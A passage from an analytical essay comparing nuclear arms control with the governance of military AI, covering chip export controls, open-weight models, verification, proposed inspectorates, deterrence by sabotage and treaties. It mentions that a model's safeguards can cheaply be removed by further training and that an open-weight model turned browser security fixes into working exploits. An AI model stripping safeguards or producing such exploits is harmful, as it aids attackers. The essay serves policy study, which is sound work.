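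The effects seem to have begun immediately. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the company would expect to need a year or more to release one if it lost all its overseas compute.

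A rival, Z.ai, is also behind schedule, partly because of the rule and partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Z.ai has meanwhile released a smaller model with a new design, which it says matches models three or four times the size. Restrictions on compute give developers a strong incentive to find designs that need less of it.

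These are early reports from insiders, and the rule is a few weeks old. If they are right, chip controls can delay a Chinese lab by perhaps six months per model. The case for nuclear export controls is similar, since they could slow a determined state even when, as Kemp argued about centrifuges, they could not stop it. But six months is a much larger part of an AI race than of a ten-year weapons programme.

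### Models that anyone can copy

Training a model produces a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Some developers keep this file secret and sell access to the model. Others publish the file, making the model "open-weight", so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed out that companies and governments could then customise the model and run it on their own systems. Chip rules do not apply to downloads, and the developer cannot recall the file. Unlike a state that sells a centrifuge, the developer also keeps what it supplies. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

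Estimates put open-weight models about three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. American government testers judged in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The estimates differ because the testers use different tasks and test different models.

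Overall ability may be the wrong measure for military purposes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found in October that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 also did significantly worse than the newest closed models. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have not released.

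A state would not need the best model to carry out cyberattacks, because one that is half a year old can still do harm. When a software maker publishes the code for a security fix before users receive the update, an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

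A state that downloaded a model would still need chips to run it, but not many. At one byte per parameter, a model with 750 billion parameters takes up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips. A state held to the American limit of about 750 H100s could run dozens of copies. Denying a state the chips to train a leading model is therefore much more practical than denying it the chips to run one. Running thousands of AI agents would take far more hardware, so chip controls would still affect how much a state could use a downloaded model.

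Governments have mostly decided not to control model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of some weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally abolished the category for model weights. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

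On this evidence, chips are a reasonable counterpart to fissile material for training the most advanced models, but a poor one for almost everything armies might do with slightly older models. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the best in the world within a year or less. The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability therefore falls much faster than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb.

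### Is there a civil kind and a military kind?

Klyman and Piliero also argue that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and military use. A model that helps scientists design drugs could also help someone make a poison, and no setting separates the two uses. They are right about AI but overstate the contrast. They say reprocessing has no peaceful purpose, but Japan and France have both done it to make reactor fuel.

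The more important difference is that nuclear inspectors can measure how close material is to military use. Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent was alarming because hardly any civilian use required it. AI models have no similar measure, because the same improvements that make a model better at writing office software also make it better at finding weaknesses in an enemy's software.

AI Frontiers adds that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so a country can do without it. AI may end up in almost every industry. The NPT could offer states reactors in return for giving up bombs, because most could get what they wanted from nuclear energy without bomb-grade material. A government that gave up advanced AI to reassure its neighbours would also give up much of AI's economic value.

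### From a public model to a military one

Meta released its language model Llama to researchers in February 2023, and within about a week its weights had leaked online. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on a tool they had built from Llama. They had trained the model further on military dialogues to help process intelligence and answer questions for operational decisions. Reuters reported this in November 2024.

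The conversion took at most sixteen months. It broke Meta's terms of use, which prohibited military applications, but Meta could only object. A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

It is unclear whether the Chinese tool worked well. The researchers used only about 100,000 dialogues, a tiny amount by the standards of the field, and there is no public evidence that soldiers ever relied on it. Adapting a model is inexpensive, but an army also has to connect it to its own data, test it in realistic conditions and teach people when to trust it. Getting the fissile material for a bomb is harder than building a crude device from it, whereas almost anyone can get a crude military AI tool and most of the work comes afterwards.

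The American armed forces also use commercial models, and a dispute with one supplier shows how little separates the commercial and military markets. Anthropic sells its Claude models to businesses and the public, and in November 2024 it began offering them to American defence and intelligence agencies through the data company Palantir. It later sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

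The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

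Anthropic and the US government both assumed that a general-purpose model could do military work, but they disagreed about who should decide which work it did. When Canada sold India a reactor, it could at least ask for a promise of peaceful use and check for missing plutonium. Anthropic wanted a narrower promise from its own government, and could enforce it only through its contract and its technical control over the model. An army that objects to a supplier having that control has a good reason to prefer open-weight models, which it can run without the developer's help.

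### Latency without a threshold

Latency carries over to AI in one respect, since a country with good engineers, chips and software companies can turn them to military use. But the steps of a nuclear programme have only loose equivalents in military AI.

| Step towards a bomb | Nearest equivalent in military AI | Why it is not a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Building an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Building a large data centre | Most large data centres serve civil customers |
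| Making enough fissile material for one weapon | Training a capable model, or downloading one | No level of ability counts as enough |
| Assembling a device | Adapting the model and connecting it to military systems | Armies do this gradually, one task at a time |
| Testing | Trials and exercises | Outsiders may notice nothing unusual |

A count of latent AI powers would depend even more on the definition than the nuclear counts do. If a state only has to be able to put a downloaded model to some military use within a few months, most states with a modern army would qualify. If it has to be able to train one of the world's best models, the list might include only the United States and China. China might not qualify either, because Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

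Breakout time has the same problem. An analyst could estimate how long an army would need to adapt a model to plan air strikes, but would learn little from that about how dangerous the adapted model would be. The danger depends on the army's aircraft, missiles and intelligence, and on how well its enemy uses AI.

The lack of a threshold also makes restraint hard to show. Japan can leave its plutonium under IAEA seals, and its neighbours can see that it has not built a bomb. In Fuhrmann's theory, a latent nuclear state is safer if it convinces its rivals that it will stop short of building a bomb. A state with a strong AI industry has no obvious place to stop, and its rivals would have little reason to believe that its army was not using what its companies sell.

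AI Frontiers is right that the military value of AI increases more gradually than that of nuclear weapons, though the nuclear threshold is less sharp than the article implies. Historians still argue about when Israel and India became nuclear states, and Iran's enemies attacked it before it had a bomb. Still, a single crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. A country whose army has slightly better software than its neighbours' has an advantage, but not one that makes every other state reconsider going to war with it.

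A threshold could still emerge later. AI Frontiers acknowledges that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might give whoever built it first a lasting lead, which would be closer to the American monopoly of 1945. But nobody has established how a government would recognise such a system in a rival's data centre, or how long the lead would last if the weights leaked. States could also agree on a threshold, such as weapons that choose their own targets, but a software update could give a weapon that ability without any change an inspector could see from outside.

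### What inspectors could check

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates, partly from satellite images and the size of the cooling equipment, that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Such estimates depend on knowing which chips are inside. An inspector who could read serial numbers on site would do better, and Nvidia's count at Megaspeed is an example of what that can reveal.

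Totals for a whole country are less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares a count of the chips China seems to have, 2.7 million H100-equivalents including rented ones, with an estimate of 2.8 million based on the work its AI industry does. The match is encouraging, but the second figure involves a lot of guesswork, and a secret military cluster could be smaller than the margin of error.

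Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. Asterisk noted in 2023 that outsiders can locate a cluster of servers but can't easily tell whether its owners are using it for good or ill. *What does it take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors would later check that these records could really have produced the saved weights. Inspectors would also track chip sales, since a developer with enough unregistered chips could train a model undetected. The estimates of smuggling show that governments are far from being able to track those sales.

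Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider set of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and found that states could eventually combine six fairly independent approaches. These include security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. If one approach failed, others might still detect cheating. But many of the necessary devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and the study covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips.

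A more recent article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argues that the United States and China need not wait for such devices, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This might work for a limit on training new models, since training the largest ones takes many people and much equipment. But the companies would have to let the rival country's auditors near their most valuable secrets.

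An inspector can confirm that a plutonium store is empty, but no method could show that a state had deleted every copy of a model, because a set of weights fits on a few portable drives. Inspectors would also struggle to find a model running on a handful of servers or inside a drone. Even a full record of what a model had done might not show whether it had analysed a satellite image for a harvest forecast or an air strike.

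Rules on military use would also require more intrusive inspections than the NPT, which gives inspectors no right to see the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states. To verify a limit on what an army does with AI, inspectors would need access to its command systems, which hold the secrets a government is least willing to share.

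## Which rules for military AI have been modelled on the nuclear ones, and would they work?

People have proposed rules for AI modelled on the nuclear ones, though inspectors would find it very hard to check what an army does with AI. Some want an agency like the IAEA. Others draw on the NPT, a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international ownership, or nuclear deterrence. Most of these proposals concern the most advanced AI in general and would affect armed forces only indirectly. Governments have also signed several declarations on military AI, but none is binding.

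### An inspectorate for AI

In May 2023, three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power and leave weaker models alone. It could require audits, inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and limit how developers released them.

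The next month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he liked the idea but that only member states could create such an agency. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He told the *Guardian* that October that he would start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change, then add an international research centre for AI safety, and perhaps one day create an equivalent of the IAEA.

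The IAEA took decades to acquire its present inspection powers. Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 and it opened in 1957, but it began to inspect all the nuclear material in most countries only after the NPT came into force. Its board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. At the same pace, an AI agency proposed in 2023 would get its equivalent of the Additional Protocol in 2067.

A bigger problem is that the IAEA mostly monitors regional powers, while the great powers have never accepted equally intrusive inspections (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, 2024). The agency's standard agreement also lets a non-nuclear-weapon state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. An AI agency with the same limits would inspect companies but not military headquarters.

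Supporters of an inspectorate can reply that companies, not armies, build the most advanced models. A government can fine a company or shut it down, which it can't do to another state. Emery‑Xu and colleagues agree that this makes inspection more feasible, and add that a neutral agency could reassure other countries that a government's companies were obeying the rules. But they doubt that governments will leave AI to companies for long. Even if governments did, the agency would learn what a general-purpose model could do before an army adapted it, but little about what the army did with it afterwards.

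Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke at a UN Security Council meeting on AI in September 2026. Altman asked for fast reporting of incidents and common standards for measuring what AI can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei's suggestions included systems for states to assess and verify the most advanced AI, and narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The United States rejected international controls at the meeting, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

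### Norms, experts and accidents

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). The first is that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states build them into treaties and institutions. The histories of Sweden and Australia partly support this, but neither country had the bomb.

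For the leading powers, the taboo on using nuclear weapons is a closer precedent, since it applies to states that have the weapons. But a taboo depends on people noticing when someone breaks it. The whole world would know about a nuclear attack, but after an air strike outsiders may never learn whether a person or a program picked the target.

The second lesson is that a community of experts can get arms control started. In the late 1950s and 1960s, American scientists and strategists worked out why defences against missiles might make nuclear war more likely, and discussed it with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put it to him in 1967, but five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited such defences. The cost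 of the defences and doubts about whether they worked were also major reasons for the treaty.

AI has plenty of experts, but many work for competing companies. The closest thing to an independent community of experts is the UN's new scientific panel on AI. The panel could give rival governments a shared set of facts, but the General Assembly limited it to non-military AI when creating it in 2025.

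Maas's third lesson comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are normal in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. In November 1979 a training program got into the live computers of the American air defence command and showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the radars and found no sign of one. In 2003 American Patriot batteries, which can identify and fire at targets largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq and killed three airmen, even though soldiers were supervising the batteries.

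Maas concludes that promises of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate for many military uses of AI. This is a problem for campaigners, whose main demand is human control. A supervisor who has seconds to decide, and knows only what the machine displays, may simply approve its recommendations. Rules could still reduce the harm by limiting where a weapon operates, for how long and against what kinds of target.

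### A club, a cap or a monopoly

Emery‑Xu and colleagues compare three international arrangements for AI with military uses. Under the first, which they call "NPT+", a few powers would keep the technology, agree on norms for using it, deny it to everyone else and compensate them with some of its economic benefits.

The leading powers would probably like this arrangement because it preserves their lead. It would also need less intrusive inspection, since tracking goods between countries is easier than checking what happens inside them. Cheating would also matter less, because the tenth state to get a powerful weapon changes the balance of power far less than the first.

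But NPT+ would do little about competition inside the club. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, extra warheads added relatively little, which made it easier to agree on limits. Nobody knows whether AI will reach a similar point. If every improvement keeps bringing a military advantage, members will keep racing and may skip safety work to stay ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore see non-proliferation as a possible foundation that other rules might have to supplement.

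The second arrangement is a verified limit on developing AI, which would apply to the leading powers as well. States could enforce it themselves, or an international agency could have the power to block large training runs. Such a limit works only if others can detect and stop a cheater before it gains a decisive advantage. If inspectors need two months to notice a forbidden project and governments need three more to stop it, the limit works only if gaining that advantage takes more than five months.

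Inspectors could enforce a simple rule, such as a ban on all training above a certain amount of compute, more quickly than one that allows some large projects and forbids others. But no simple rule solves the problem of secrecy. An inspector can count shells without making them less useful, whereas a cyber weapon loses most of its value once the other side knows how it works.

The third arrangement is an international monopoly. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed one for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant, while countries kept the harmless work. The report concluded that inspection alone could never provide security. It also proposed spreading the plants around the world, so that a country that seized the ones on its soil would gain only a limited lead.

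President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added a provision that no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and work out the controls later. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent and soon lapsed.

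Better wording probably would not have saved it. Stalin was already building a bomb, and neither side would accept a period in which only the other had one.

In the AI version, an international body would control the most advanced chips and train the most powerful models. Because nobody else would have those chips, inspectors would not need to find out what each country was training. Emery‑Xu and colleagues think this could suit AI better than it suited nuclear energy, since large AI projects have big advantages over small ones and a body that was far ahead might stay ahead.

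Whoever controlled that body would have enormous power, and poorer countries would have reason to distrust it. One technical remedy might be to give each major power a digital key, so that training could start only if they all consented. Another might be to put the data centres where any major power could destroy them. Both ideas could reassure governments that already wanted an international monopoly. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but it doesn't want the same for AI. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

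### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that great powers will not trust one another. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They fear that a state with a monopoly on superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of the technology. Rival states would therefore have strong reasons to stop any one state from developing superintelligence first.

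*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state tempted to race ahead would hold back because it would expect its rivals to spy on the project, sabotage the training, attack the data centre through its computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. The paper recommends that governments make the threat more stable by spelling out how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

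Non-proliferation is a separate part of the strategy, aimed mainly at terrorists and other dangerous small groups. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, protect model weights from theft and require safeguards in models. The great powers' interests overlap most here, as they did over the NPT.

Threatening to strike a rival's AI project before it succeeds is closer to threatening a preventive strike on an enemy's nuclear plants than to mutual assured destruction. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. A state trying to stop an AI project would have to guess how close its rival was to success. If it waited too long, the threat would be useless, and if it panicked, it might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

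Great powers have considered such strikes on one another but decided against them. In 1963, Kennedy's government looked at ways to attack China's nuclear plants and sounded out Moscow about joint action. In 1969, after China had the bomb, Soviet officials asked Americans how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The states that suffered such attacks, Iraq, Syria and Iran, were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons.

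A state could also sabotage a rival without bombing anything, by quietly corrupting the software to ruin a training run. This would probably be much less likely to start a war, and AI companies have many employees whom a foreign service could recruit. But the delay would last only until the victim found the corruption, and the victim would then have a reason to hide its next project. The threat of sabotage would also not limit the AI that armies already use, because no one would bomb a data centre to stop a rival from analysing satellite images faster.

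### Have great powers ever given up a weapon they needed?

The NPT placed its heaviest obligations on states without the bomb and left the five nuclear-weapon states largely unrestricted. The military uses of AI that cause most concern are in the armed forces of leading powers and countries at war. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that today's wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Keeping such systems from states that lack them might prevent some harm, but it would not restrict the existing systems.

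A better precedent would be an agreement that restrained the strongest states. Emery‑Xu and colleagues claim that there is no clear historical case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful weapon without having a ready substitute for it. They consider three apparent exceptions (the treaties on biological weapons, outer space and missile defence), and the table adds three more.

| Agreement | Limit on the major powers | Possible substitute | How others could check |
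|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Number, size and guns of battleships | None proven at the time | Battleships are hard to hide |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Missiles on land and at sea | Tracking from the ground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | No inspections |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Very few missile defences | The threat of retaliation | Satellites |
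| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No chemical weapons | Conventional and nuclear weapons | International inspectors |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | No nuclear test explosions | Computer simulation and old test data | Seismic and other sensors |

The ban on biological weapons strongly supports the claim. British officials thought germ weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also fits, since a bomb in orbit had few advantages over a missile in a silo.

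Emery-Xu and colleagues say the ABM Treaty limited the deployment of missile defences, but its fifth article also banned developing and testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The two superpowers accepted those limits for decades, but the defences of the time worked badly, and the United States left the treaty in 2002 when it thought it could build better ones.

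The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for verified limits on the major powers, contrary to the article's broader claim that no treaty since the mid-nineteenth century is one. The United States, Russia and China all accept inspections under it. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States in 2023. The article's claim about substitutes still holds, because modern armies had better ways to kill protected troops. Compliance has been imperfect, since Britain found that Russia had used a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

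The 1922 naval treaty is the best counterexample. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of their day, and most admirals did not believe that aircraft or submarines could replace them. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy still agreed to scrap many ships, mostly stop building battleships for ten years and limit new ones to 35,000 tons. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice that it would leave. The example is only partial, because navies kept the battleships they had and spent more on cruisers and aircraft carriers.

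The test ban is another partial one. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and all five nuclear-weapon states had stopped test explosions by 1996, which made new designs harder to develop. But by then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and had less to learn from further tests. The treaty banning tests has never entered into force.

The claim is also hard to refute because scholars usually decide after the fact whether a weapon had a substitute, so almost any successful treaty can look like a case of giving up something unimportant. A more careful version is that major powers have sometimes limited the number, size or testing of weapons they valued when they could see what the others were doing, but have rarely given up such a weapon altogether.

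That version gives some idea of which military uses of AI governments might restrict. Nobody needs AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, because people can do it. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over that decision. Their statement is not binding and neither side can check whether the other is complying, but both give up little by keeping to it.

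A remotely piloted drone is a reasonable substitute for a weapon that attacks people without an operator, until the enemy jams the drone's radio link. Jamming in Ukraine has pushed both sides towards drones that can finish an attack on their own, so remotely piloted drones are becoming a worse substitute. Software that sorts intelligence or plans operations has hardly any substitute, and a ban on it is very unlikely.

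### What governments have signed

The table lists international texts on AI. The first two rows cover only military AI, the third covers autonomous weapons, and the last two cover advanced AI in general.

| Text | Who supports it | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, without China or Russia | No | Nobody |
| REAIM summit declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending, without the United States or China | No | Nobody |
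| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to the convention, with no agreed rules yet | Undecided | Undecided |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | At least nine governments and nine companies, without the United States or China | No | Outside evaluators, in some cases |
| Guterres's proposed framework, November 2026 | A proposal so far | Undecided | "Independent" oversight, not yet designed |

The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will review new systems for legality, test them, be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways, and train the people who use them. Most careful armies would want to do these things anyway. The first version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the version that other states endorsed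 that November left this out.

REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, has lost the support of the strongest states. The United States and China both backed the call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the text but China did not, and neither country endorsed the one in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remained unrestricted.

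Only the UN talks on autonomous weapons could soon produce binding rules on a kind of weapon. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members have discussed the subject for more than ten years and decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 their review conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

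The members instead gave a group of government experts until the end of 2028 to draft an "international instrument", starting in 2027, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, and it does at least move the talks from discussion to drafting. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The campaign Stop Killer Robots said the decision would delay a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people. By its count, 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

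Those 98 states could write a treaty elsewhere without the United States and Russia. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008, and the treaties made both weapons less acceptable. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and in 2025 five European countries near Russia decided to leave the landmine treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind mainly the states its supporters are least worried about.

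President Macron's Paris Call of 9 November is about the safety of advanced AI. Its signatories promise common methods for testing models, ways to shut them down, and faster warnings about serious incidents. The text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has no clause on military use. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, said the Call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

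The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported a Canadian list of six countries and ten companies, with a note that the Call was open to new signatories. Google and Meta did not sign.

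Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons was "a recipe for catastrophe", and again called for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

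### What could states get in return?

States without the bomb accepted inspections under the NPT partly because the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology. Emery‑Xu and colleagues suggest that countries outside an AI club could similarly use powerful models over the internet without having the models themselves. This would work only if those countries could get most of AI's benefits without the dangerous parts. If the chips that run an ordinary economy can also run dangerous AI, those countries would lose too much by going without the chips.

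Access over the internet is also less secure than a reactor, because the supplier can switch it off at any moment, while a country that has bought a reactor keeps the building and usually some fuel. Many leaders want more than access. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models.

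The participants in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which would give poorer countries a basic amount of computing power. They did not ask those countries for restraint in exchange, but suppliers could. Suppliers might sell chips, or pay for a shared pool, on condition that inspectors could count the chips and learn about large training runs. This would resemble the nuclear suppliers' rule of 1992, which made sales depend on safeguards. A country that can download a fairly recent open-weight model for free would have less reason to accept the conditions.

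Even a generous offer of this kind would not restrain the United States or China, which already have the technology. They would want restraint from each other, as the superpowers did when they limited missile defences. Emery-Xu and colleagues think an agreement between them is easiest before either side is far ahead, because a government that doesn't know whether it will win a race has more reason to limit it. Poorer countries might gain from such an agreement, but they can't bring one about by accepting chips.

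### Can norms form before a disaster?

Many nuclear rules followed a shock. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Exporters tightened their rules after India's test in 1974, and the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. These cases do not prove that governments will restrain military AI only after it has killed a great many people.

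States have sometimes restricted weapons before they were in wide use. In 1995, members of the convention under which autonomous weapons are now discussed banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban. States also agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica, orbit and the seabed before anyone had put them there. In each case, the armed forces had little invested in what they gave up. That is still true of AI that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, but no longer true of AI that helps choose targets.

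Close calls can sometimes lead governments to agree on rules without a disaster. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships and aircraft harassed one another at sea, and several collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for how crews should behave near each other and required the two navies to meet every year to review incidents. It did not limit weapons or provide for inspectors. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous military systems.

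Such an agreement would suit the leading powers better than most rules borrowed from the NPT, because each could follow it without revealing how its systems work. It would also require them to admit to one another when those systems failed. Bengio asked the Security Council for a shared way to report AI incidents, and the Paris Call promises something similar for companies and governments. Neither the United States nor China has signed the Call, and armed forces usually keep their accidents secret.
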